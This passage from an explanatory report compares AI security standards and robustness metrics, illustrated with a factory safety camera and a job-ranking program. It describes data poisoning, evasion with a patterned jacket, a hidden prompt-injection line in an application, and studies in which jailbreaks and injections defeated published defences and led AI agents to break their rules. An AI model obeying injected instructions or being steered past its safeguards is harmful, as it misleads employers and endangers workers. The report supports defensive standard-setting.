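The draft covers only AI-specific security. Conventional security requirements still apply, according to the preview from CEN-CENELEC, so a provider also needs something like ISO/IEC 27001 or IEC 62443 for its servers and networks. The draft has no normative references (other documents that a reader must apply to comply), so any mandatory test method has to be in its own text.

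The draft still matters to the camera's maker even though machinery is now in Section B, because the maker can use standards cited under the AI Act for the new machinery requirements in the meantime. CEN-CENELEC also allow providers to apply the draft to systems that are not high-risk.

### The camera, clause by clause

The contents list gives the steps in order, from describing the system's situation to documenting the results. The maker first describes the circumstances in which the camera will operate. CEN-CENELEC use "circumstances" for short-term conditions and "environment" for structural and long-term factors. For the camera, a night shift with visiting contractors would be a circumstance, while the environment would include the layout of the hall and the factory's network.

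The maker also has to identify the assets that matter for security, using a mandatory annex on AI-specific assets. The training pictures and the model are obvious candidates, but the settings matter too. If the camera stops the press whenever the model gives a probability of at least 50 per cent that a person is in view, an attacker could raise that threshold to 99 per cent without changing the model. The press would then keep running at any lower probability.

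Vulnerabilities and threats come next, each in its own clause. Each clause has a subclause that requires or describes links to the other category and to the measures. For example, a maker could record that it uses pictures from public websites (a vulnerability), that somebody might publish poisoned pictures there (a threat), and that it checks a sample of the pictures by hand (a measure). These links should make gaps easier to see, such as a threat with no measure.

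CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that greatly changes the system's behaviour. This fits invisible changes to pixels, but not a jacket with a bright pattern across the chest. The definition of model evasion is wider, covering any input on which an attacker can alter the system's correct behaviour. The clause on measures is headed "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", so it should cover the jacket too. But a manufacturer who relied on the narrower definition might test only invisible pixel changes, which nobody can make by walking through a factory, and approve a camera that the jacket defeats.

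The worker who wears the pattern to avoid stops is again a borderline case, because the draft's definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties" and he is neither malicious nor clearly a third party. But the introduction tells readers to take foreseeable misuse into account, which gives the maker a reason to include him.

The clause on risks combines the probability of an incident with the size of the loss or disruption. A note to the definition refers to harm to "an organization", which is normal in information security but inadequate for a press. A maker that counted only its own losses, or the factory's, could underrate a rare attack that crushes someone's hand. The introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so this reading is probably unintended.

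The draft has no separate risk management system. Its results feed into the provider's overall risk management, which the draft standard prEN 18228 covers. Under that standard, providers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the security work may depend on a limit that the camera's maker has set.

### Five kinds of measure

The longest clause covers measures and takes up about twelve pages. For data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, it has separate subclauses on the five tasks in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. CEN-CENELEC give "control" a narrower meaning than ISO/IEC 27001, where the word covers any protective measure. Here it is a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. For the camera, the five tasks might lead to measures like these:

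| Task | Poisoned training pictures | Pattern on a jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept pictures only from known sources | Train the model on patterned clothing |
| Detect | Have a second person check a sample of the labels | Compare the camera with a floor sensor |
| Respond | Stop training and withdraw the affected version | Stop the press and call a supervisor |
| Resolve | Remove the pictures and retrain | Retrain on the pattern and test again |
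| Control | Keep an earlier, trusted version ready | Run the press slowly until the new model is ready |

Speed matters much more for the camera than for office software. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers three metres in less than two seconds, and the camera has to detect the attack and stop the press within that time. An analyst who finds the pattern in the records the next morning can protect other workers, but not the first victim. If the attack is on a program that ranks job applications, detecting it a day later may be soon enough, because the employer can rank the applications again before inviting anyone.

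The draft gives much less space to language models. Its subclause on generative AI starts on page 35, and the clause on testing starts on page 36. The contents list doesn't divide the subclause into the five tasks. The definitions distinguish direct prompt injection, where the attacker types instructions into the system, from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in a document or web page. The hidden line in the job application is probably an indirect injection, since the program reads it while processing a file. About a page is little space for an attack that affects many recruitment programs and that no known defence reliably stops.

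### Testing, acceptance criteria and documentation

The testing clause has headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers and look for any way in. Another heading is for life-cycle triggers, presumably events such as retraining after which the provider must test again. If so, this would address a weakness of certificates for trained models, which may no longer apply after the next update.

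A subclause on adversarial testing deals with the attacker's knowledge. A tester with a copy of the camera's model can calculate an effective pattern, while a tester without one has to try patterns and see whether the press stops. The same camera may look much safer in the second test. Even if two providers measure the success rate the same way, they can compare results only if their testers assumed the same knowledge, effort and conditions.

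The last subclause on testing, "Acceptance criteria", takes up at most a fraction of a page. According to the contents list, it starts on page 39, as do two other testing subclauses and the clause on documentation. That is enough space for a rule on how providers should set and justify their criteria, but hardly enough for values that suit cameras, scan software and recruitment programs.

Finally, the provider documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and the relevant parts of the instructions for use. For the camera, the instructions could tell the factory to issue plain work jackets and to keep visitors in patterned clothes away from the press. Such advice is useful, but Guide 51 ranks information for users last among the ways to reduce risk, because people forget it.

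### "Objective criteria" and permitted alternatives

The scope of prEN 18282 includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. If the final standard contains these criteria, they would be its most important addition to Article 15, which only requires solutions to be "appropriate".

A criterion can be objective without setting a level of performance. Two assessors would normally agree on whether a maker has recorded the source of every training picture, but this criterion concerns an activity. They could also agree on whether a pattern hid a person in more than two of 1,000 specified trials. Only the trials give direct evidence of how well the camera resists the attack. The draft's subclause on acceptance criteria is short, so most of its criteria probably concern activities.

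Principle 3 in the introduction weakens the promise. It states that AI security techniques are not equally mature or available for all systems. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. A company that builds a recruitment program on another company's language model often cannot retrain the model, so a requirement to do so would exclude it from the market or force it to claim compliance falsely. Defences also become outdated quickly, so a standard that required a particular defence against evasion could oblige makers to keep using it after attackers had learned to defeat it.

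The provider makes the first judgement about what is attainable, and cost will influence that judgement. Where providers assess themselves, as they do for recruitment systems, nobody outside the company has to examine the justification before the product goes on sale, although a market surveillance authority can ask for it later.

The objective criteria could describe either how to carry out a particular technique well or what result a provider must reach. On the first reading, a provider that chooses a different technique is not covered by them. On the second, it may choose its method but must still reach the result. The scope supports the second reading, since it refers to whether a solution achieves a goal. Principle 3 and the objective criteria are then compatible, but the standard has to state the results, or at least give a procedure that leads different providers to similar results.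 Criteria that providers set for themselves can do this only if the providers first agree on how to measure the result.

Principle 4 adds that the measures offer no guarantee against all possible attacks. No measures could offer one, but this caveat applies equally to a camera that a pattern defeats once in a million attempts and to one that a pattern defeats half the time.

### The public enquiry of 2026

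CEN-CENELEC opened the public enquiry on the draft on 7 May 2026. It was due to close on 6 July in Serbia, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), and on 15 July in Germany, according to DIN (2026). Nordic standards bodies ran a webinar on 22 June to present the draft and explain how to comment, as SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026) announced. Reading the full text in Germany cost at least €149.80.

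None of these bodies gives the outcome in its catalogue or announcement. iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. In October 2026 CEN-CENELEC published a report on the AI committee's latest meeting under a headline about the "final stretch" before publication of the harmonised standards. That month they also announced that the first European AI standard had appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission can cite prEN 18282 there only once it is finished.

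The enquiry's outcome matters more than usual because CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards. Normally the drafters revise a text after the enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the final version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a positive enquiry can now lead straight to publication. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts to prepare immediately. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

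This could leave known mistakes in the standard for a while. Suppose a commenter pointed out that the definition of an adversarial example does not fit the patterned jacket. If the national bodies approved the draft and skipped the final vote, the definition could be published unchanged. But companies would benefit from getting a usable text sooner, since they otherwise have to interpret Article 15(5) on their own.

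The timing of EN 18286, the related standard on quality management, is a rough guide to when prEN 18282 will appear. CEN and CENELEC announced in late October 2025 that the enquiry on EN 18286 would start within weeks. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed it as published and prEN 18282 as still under development. EN 18286 therefore took at most about nine months from enquiry to publication. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be published by early 2027, close to the planned date.

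On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Publishing the result of each enquiry, with the main objections, would be an easy first step.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and the British code behind it

ETSI finished its AI security standard sooner. The standard is based on the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025 and wanted ETSI to turn into an international standard. ETSI issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, a few months later and then turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national standards bodies approved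 EN 304 223 and calls it the first globally applicable European Standard for AI cybersecurity.

The standard keeps the code's thirteen principles and groups them into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It divides the work among developers, the organisations that operate the systems, and those who control the data. The camera's maker would test the model and publish security updates, and the factory would monitor the camera's behaviour. When the camera is retired, somebody has to dispose of the model and its data securely so that a buyer of second-hand equipment cannot extract them.

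Some provisions are more practical than anything in Article 15. Developers who train on public data must document where and how they obtained it, because poisoning is often discovered only after training, if at all. If a website is later found to have hosted poisoned pictures, the camera's maker can check whether it downloaded any. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for the model components they release, so that buyers can detect later tampering.

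The standard leaves about as much open on evasion as the Act does. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, but no provision defines how many attacks may succeed. The word "baseline" in the title refers to a minimum set of practices, rather than a minimum level of resistance.

Anyone can download ETSI's EN 304 223 for free. Following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission requested the Act's standards from CEN and CENELEC. A camera maker could still use it to prepare for prEN 18282, since records of data sources and security tests will be useful under both.

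### NIST's taxonomy, profile and overlays

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose second edition appeared in March 2025, is the most detailed public classification of attacks. It treats predictive AI, such as the camera, separately from generative AI, and classifies attacks on each by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories give developers most of what they need to write a threat model.

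A threat model for the camera might state that the attacker wants to pass unseen, can print any pattern on clothing, cannot touch the camera, and has no copy of the model. NIST calls an attack without inside knowledge "black-box" and one with full knowledge "white-box". If the maker built the camera on a model anyone can download, the black-box assumption is hard to justify, because an attacker can study the same model.

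For generative AI, NIST adds misuse of the model as a possible goal of the attacker, for example getting it to produce instructions that its developer has blocked. This goal has no close equivalent for the camera. The victim is often a third party, whose interests ISO/IEC 27090 mostly does not cover. NIST also discusses the limits of known defences in some detail. The taxonomy is a report, so it contains no requirements, but it gives drafters and testers a shared vocabulary.

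The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until the end of January 2026, and planned a fuller draft. The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI, which is a broader scope than that of the European standards. A hospital with no AI systems could use it to plan for forged emails written by a language model. For each outcome in the framework, the draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3, which helps an organisation decide what to do first but doesn't measure how well a system resists attack.

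The control overlays are closer to day-to-day security work. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, for a particular situation. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper covering five cases: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST published an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026.

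Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as the number of failed log-ins before the system locks an account. An overlay can suggest values for these blanks. In principle, NIST could set a limit on successful attacks this way, but it would first need a test as unambiguous as counting failed log-ins. US federal agencies already have to choose controls from SP 800-53, so the overlays could affect what they buy, even though private companies can ignore them.

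Only prEN 18282 is designed to give providers a presumption of conformity with Article 15(5). The documents compare as follows:

| Document | Type and status | Binding or advisory | Attacks covered | Numerical levels of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance standard, published October 2026 | Advisory | At least a dozen, including poisoning, evasion, inference, theft and prompt injection | None required, as it only gives guidance |
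| prEN 18282 | Draft European standard with requirements, publication planned for January 2027 | Voluntary, with legal effect if the Commission cites it | Data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws, threats to generative AI | None in the scope, which promises "objective criteria" |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard with baseline requirements, published | Voluntary | Adversarial attacks, poisoning and conventional attacks, across the life cycle | None |
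| NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Taxonomy, March 2025 edition | Advisory | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks, prompt injection, misuse | None |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Advisory | Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI | None; priorities from 1 to 3 |
| NIST, control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025; outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Advisory, though federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue | Depends on the use case | None for attacks on models; some controls have blanks to fill in |

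## How robustness and resistance to attack are measured

Any limit on errors or successful attacks, whether in prEN 18282 or in one of NIST's overlays, has to be defined in terms of a specific measure. Researchers use several measures, and a system that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Five quantities

Suppose a test set contains N images. The model's answer for image i is f(xᵢ), and the right answer is yᵢ. The simplest quantity is accuracy on unaltered data, or clean accuracy:

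clean accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

To measure accuracy under natural corruption, testers damage every image in K realistic ways, for example by blurring or darkening it. If cₖ(xᵢ) is image i after damage of kind k, then

corruption accuracy = (number of pairs i, k with f(cₖ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / (N × K)

This average weights every kind of damage equally, even if the factory has steam every day and a blurred lens once a year.

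Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the model stays right under every permitted change δ. The tester first fixes a limit ε on the size of the change, for example that no pixel value may move by more than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1:

worst-case accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ no larger than ε) / N

Testers cannot try every change δ to an image, so they run programs that search for a harmful one, then count the images for which the search fails. A poor search overlooks harmful changes, so this count is an upper limit on the number of images for which no harmful change exists.

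Certified accuracy approaches the same number from below. It counts an image only if somebody has proved that no permitted change can alter the right answer:

certified accuracy = (number of images with such a proof) / N

A model may resist every change without anyone being able to prove it. The quantities therefore always fall in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ measured accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

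The attack success rate after k attempts is the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts works:

success rate(k) = (targets on which one of the first k attempts works) / (targets attacked)

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, and a lower rate is better. It doesn't require a limit on how much an attacker changes the input, so testers can use it for attacks such as a patterned jacket or a hidden instruction. They usually exclude cases that the system already gets wrong without an attack.

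### Two cameras and 1,000 invented images

In this invented example, two factory cameras, A and B, each process the same 1,000 images, of which 500 show a person. Camera A finds 480 of these people and camera B finds 490. The testers then try to hide each person a camera has found by changing the pattern on the person's clothes, and each new pattern counts as one attempt.

| Quantity (invented figures) | Camera A | Camera B | Better |
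|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | A |
| Corruption accuracy, four kinds of damage | 3,480 of 4,000 (87%) | 3,240 of 4,000 (81%) | A |
| Accuracy under the best attack tried, pixel changes up to 0.004 | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | B |
| Certified accuracy, same limit | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | B |
| Attack success rate, 1 pattern | 96 of 480 (20%) | 49 of 490 (10%) | B |
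| Attack success rate, 100 patterns | 240 of 480 (50%) | 294 of 490 (60%) | A |

The third and fourth rows give bounds on the true worst-case accuracy, which is between 0 and 15 per cent for camera A and between 42 and 64 per cent for camera B. The ranges don't overlap, so B has the higher worst-case accuracy on these images at this limit, and a stronger attack could not change that.

The last two rows disagree even though they use the same patterns on the same people. Camera B might resist most patterns but have an unusual weakness that a patient attacker eventually finds. A worker who can wear something different every day gets a hundred attempts in a few months, compared with one for a visitor who walks through the hall once.

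Camera A is the better choice if the factory expects dirt and bad light, and camera B is better if it expects invisible changes to pixels. Somebody would need access to the video feed to make those changes, though, and ordinary security measures already protect the feed.

### ISO/IEC TS 4213 on classification performance

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification for models that sort things into classes, covers the first row of the table. It sets out five steps: determine the task, specify the metrics, conduct the evaluation, collect the outputs and generate the results (ISO, 2022).

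The firm requirements concern fair comparison between models. Testers must use the same test data for every model they compare, the test data may not overlap with the training data, and developers may not use it to tune their settings. ISO also warns about subtler leaks. If all the pictures of cats are sharp and all the pictures of dogs are blurred, a model can learn to tell sharp from blurred instead of cats from dogs. Similarly, if a camera maker took every picture with a person in it during the day and every empty one at night, a model could learn to tell day from night instead of detecting people.

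The specification defines many metrics and leaves users to choose among them, because the choice depends on how the system will be used. Even without an attack, that choice can reverse the ranking of two systems. Camera A makes 30 errors (20 missed people and 10 false alarms), while camera B makes 100 (10 missed people and 90 false alarms), so A makes fewer errors overall but B misses fewer people.

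| Metric (invented figures) | Meaning | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers among all images | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| Recall | People found among people present | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Precision | Real people among all alarms | 98.0% | 84.5% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 97.0% | 90.7% |

Camera A scores better on three of the four metrics but misses twice as many people. A maker can follow the specification by reporting either accuracy or recall.

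TS 4213 also covers tests of whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. One, the McNemar test, uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a retrained version of camera A gets 965 images right instead of 970. If only the old version is right on 20 images and only the new one is right on 15, the test statistic is (20 − 15)² / (20 + 15), or about 0.7. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the difference is not a good reason to keep the old version.

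A full international standard, ISO/IEC 4213, is due to replace the specification and will also cover regression, clustering and recommendation. ISO's records show that it registered the draft on 29 May 2026 and then sent it to the national bodies for enquiry. The draft's published scope, like its predecessor's, covers how to measure performance but mentions no required level.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks

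Three documents cover the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, or mathematical proof, and Part 3 covers statistical methods. According to ISO, Part 3 is still a draft, and the national bodies' vote on it closed on 28 April 2026.

Part 2 begins with the domain, the set of inputs for which the network should work. In an example from ISO (2023), the faces in an image must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70 per cent of each face visible. The developer then states a property to prove, such as stability, which means that the answer stays the same while the input varies. For example, the developer could try to prove that the network still recognises a car when a picture is rotated by any angle up to five degrees.

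A formal test of stability ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The stability criterion must specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property, and two networks can be compared only if they perform the same task on the same domain with the same objective. ISO does not set the domain or the size of the rotation, so a maker could prove stability for rotations of one degree instead of five and still meet the requirement.

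Part 3 has stricter process requirements. The draft that ISO (2025) circulated in December requires the organisation to describe the intended domain and the expected disturbances, define thresholds, justify them in writing, and then test each part of the domain against them. Testers must consider each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.

The invented cameras show why the separate tests matter. Camera A could average 87 per cent with 950 right answers under blur, 950 in dim light, 930 with dirt on the lens and only 650 in steam. If camera B gets 810 right in each test, its average is lower but it does much better in steam.

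The draft offers several ways to score a system. The most direct compares performance in normal and disturbed conditions, and treats the system as robust if the drop stays below a set threshold. On this measure, a less accurate system can count as more robust. For example, if camera A's accuracy falls from 97 to 87 per cent and camera B's from 90 to 81, B counts as more robust because it drops nine points rather than ten, although it makes more mistakes in both conditions. A camera that answered at random would show no drop at all. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate accuracy requirement.

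Another method calculates the share of individual tests that fail, and a third estimates the probability that a random disturbance changes the answer. For two more mathematical measures, ISO advises testers to compare networks' scores rather than treat any score as absolute.

The user also has to set every threshold, based on the task, the context and good practice, and should do so before the assessment. If the organisation sets no threshold at the outset, it must define one during development "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A developer could therefore measure the camera's performance first and then choose a threshold it already meets. The written justification is the main safeguard against this.

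The draft covers resistance to crafted inputs in a two-sentence clause at the end. Testers can measure the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when each is changed by no more than a fixed amount, and the clause names some established methods for producing such changes. It doesn't specify the amount, the length of the search for such changes or the number of attempts. One of the methods, from 2014, is fast but weak, so a network can score well against it and fail against a stronger search.

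The clause also fits poorly with the AI Act, which classes such resistance as cybersecurity rather than robustness, as Nolte and colleagues noted. A camera maker could use the same test results for both duties, but under different headings.

Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect new data and test against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. In the factory, this testing would detect the effect of new lamps, but it would not detect a new attack unless somebody also updated the test.

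### Which part of prEN 18229 covers accuracy and robustness

None of these ISO documents gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is meant to do that, but catalogues list it under different numbers.

The older entries list the robustness standard as Part 2 of the series prEN 18229. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) gives its title as "Accuracy and robustness" and a comment period ending on 6 January 2026. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, reported that the working group had just dealt with the last requests for changes and planned to send the text to the European Commission before the public enquiry. At that point, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together.

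By May the series had changed. CEN's draft *prEN 18229-1*, which went to enquiry on 28 May, covers only logging. In July, Portail Qualité listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, DIN began projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, "Robustness".

| Part of prEN 18229 | Early 2026 | Since summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
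| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | – | Human oversight |
| 4 | – | Accuracy |
| 5 | – | Robustness |

Much of the remaining confusion comes from DIN's catalogue entry for Part 2, which still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract that describes transparency. Anyone who reads only the title will expect a draft on accuracy and robustness to appear soon. A guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also uses the old title.

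The current numbers are therefore prEN 18229-4 for accuracy and prEN 18229-5 for robustness. Judging by the order of the listings, the committee most likely split the old Part 2 and gave the halves new numbers. The German catalogue shows no draft for either part.

Both parts are behind the one on logging, which CEN plans to publish on 30 May 2027, about six months before the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply. A draft can also fail to get enough votes in its enquiry. According to ETUC, this happened to the draft standard on quality management, which also drew 1,288 comments, although CEN and CENELEC still published it by July.

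According to its scope, which the standardisation project StandICT.eu reproduces in *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 4*, Part 4 is meant to provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises this breadth, arguing that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Providers have to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances it should withstand, and the answers depend on the use, the data and the model. The Commission recognises in its request for standards that providers need at least a range of technical options, but the planned standards did not yet offer that much detail.

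For the camera, some of the detail could come from prEN 18281, a separate European draft on evaluating computer vision systems. The same committee is developing it, and its title includes the word "accuracy" but not "robustness".

### Published defences under a second test

A model's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its true accuracy under attack, and past evaluations have shown that the measured figure can be far too high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, but none had a proof. The researchers designed new attacks that stayed within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

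Seven of the nine defences relied on making the usual search for harmful changes stall, but the harmful changes still existed. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The researchers did not find this effect in the other two defences, which trained the model on crafted inputs.

After this result, researchers knew that they should test a new defence with attacks designed specifically for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues, 2020) checked how well this worked for thirteen defences from three leading conferences. The designers of most of these defences had tried such attacks themselves, but all thirteen defences fell well short of their published results.

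The nine defences were all those of a certain kind at one conference, so seven out of nine gives some indication of the typical quality of such work at the time. The second team picked its thirteen as teaching examples, so thirteen out of thirteen shows that careful authors can be wrong but is not an estimate of how often they are.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran one fixed set of attacks on more than 50 published models. The measured accuracy was lower than the published figure in all cases but one, often by more than ten percentage points. Some scores held up fairly well, however. The accuracy of a well-known 2018 model that its developers had trained on crafted inputs fell only from about 47 to 44 per cent. Using a fixed set of attacks makes results depend less on how careful the tester is,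 but it also lets developers design models to resist those particular attacks.

### Language models and agents

Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues retested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and attempts to make a model produce forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences, and human participants in a competition defeated all of them.

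The number of attempts affects measured resistance at least as much as the choice of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 60,000, or about 3 per cent, led an agent to break its rules. Yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

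Developers have begun to report several points on this curve. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 that has since been replaced, gives success rates for prompt injection of about 5 per cent after one attempt, a third after ten and more than 60 per cent after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the formula in the discussion of general security standards would give about 40 per cent after ten and over 99 per cent after a hundred. The reported rates rise more slowly, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Nobody could have calculated the rate after a hundred attempts from the rate after one.

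Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the newer problems are also less clearly defined. With images, researchers could agree on a precise limit for the attack, such as a maximum change to each pixel, and on whether the answer was wrong. A language model accepts any text, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful.

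Suppose a hidden instruction moves an applicant from fortieth place to twelfth in the program that ranks job applications. A tester who counts only first places will record a failed attack, while one who counts any improvement will record a success. Which tester has the better case depends on how many people the employer interviews, since twelfth place is high enough if it interviews fifteen but not if it interviews ten.

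Testers often use another language model to judge thousands of answers, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge flags all of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless answers, the test will record about 30 successes, three times the true number. False flags distort the result most for well-defended systems, where real successes are rare.

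Security engineers expect attacks to improve, but a robustness score that will be out of date in two years can still help a buyer compare two systems today, if both were tested against the same up-to-date attack. Such a score is less useful for a press that stays in a factory for twenty years.

### Certified bounds

Proofs avoid this decay because they cover every possible change up to a given size, including changes made by attacks not yet invented. For example, the simple linear camera from the description of evasion attacks detected a person with a score of 3, and the sizes of its weights added up to about 922. Changing every pixel value by ε can lower the score by at most 922 × ε, so no attacker can hide this person with changes smaller than 3 / 922, or about 0.0033.

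Real networks need more elaborate proofs. One widely used method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than the following radius can overturn it:

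R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, R is about 0.5. The method measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The proof has a price in accuracy. On a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs, the method certified 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. The same noisy model had a clean accuracy of 67 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. Later work has reduced this cost. By 2022 Carlini, Tramèr, Dvijotham and colleagues had reached 71 per cent certified accuracy at the same radius, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

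Randomized smoothing also takes computing time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. A manufacturer can do that once in a laboratory, but the camera still has to process noisy copies while it monitors the press. At thirty images a second, even 100 copies of each image would mean running the network 3,000 times a second.

The bigger limitation is that the proof covers only small changes. A jacket that alters 10,000 pixel values by 0.3 each makes a change of √(10,000 × 0.3²) = 30, sixty times the certified radius. The certificate remains true, but it guarantees nothing about images of a worker wearing that jacket. Attackers can therefore avoid the guarantee by making changes larger than the radius.

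ISO also points out that most proofs are local, which means that they hold around one test image and do not extend to others. A certified accuracy of 42 per cent on 1,000 images is therefore only an estimate of the certified accuracy on new images. Proofs over all possible inputs are easier where each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where the developer can state the valid range of every value.

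Robustness is hardest to prove for language models. ISO describes self-attention, the part of these models that relates each word to the others, as the most challenging component to verify formally. Text also has no obvious equivalent of ε, because the model should react to some tiny changes, such as deleting "not" from a sentence.

A certificate applies only to one exact version of a model, so retraining the model invalidates it. Moving the model to another chip can also invalidate the certificate if that chip rounds numbers differently from the calculation in the proof. ISO's draft of Part 3 of the series requires an assessment of a network on new hardware to account for changes in arithmetic where they apply.

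Certified bounds do not weaken over time, so they give regulators a lasting guarantee that no attack test can provide. However, they cover only a small set of attacks, mostly on image models, and not those the camera's most plausible attacker would use.

### Agreement between laboratories

In older fields, a test method normally comes with evidence that different laboratories get similar results from it. For a hardness test, an organiser sends pieces of the same metal to several laboratories, which follow the same written procedure, and then reports how far their results differ. A buyer can then tell whether the difference between two suppliers' figures is larger than the normal variation between laboratories.

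The AI equivalent of an interlaboratory trial would be to send one frozen model and one test procedure to several teams. Published trials of this kind are hard to find for resistance to attack. The contents lists of TS 4213 and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 include no clause on agreement between laboratories.

In November 2024, government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore presented a joint test of one openly available language model, Llama 3.1 405B. The test covered the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. It did not measure resistance to attack, where results are probably harder to reproduce because they depend on the tester's skill as well as on the system.

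The retesting studies give indirect but discouraging evidence about whether different laboratories would get the same results. Croce and Hein in effect acted as a second laboratory when they tested other people's models, and they nearly always got a lower figure than the first. Part of the gap reflects two years of progress in attacks rather than disagreement about method. A proper trial would separate these causes by having all the teams test at the same time.

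The ISO draft would not prevent such gaps. Suppose two laboratories test camera B with pixel changes of up to 0.004, using a method that the draft names. One stops the search after a minute per image and reports 64 per cent, while the other searches for an hour and reports 56 per cent. Both have followed the clause, but a buyer who sees only the two reports could conclude that the laboratories tested different cameras.

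## Can a required level of performance be set before its measurement is agreed?

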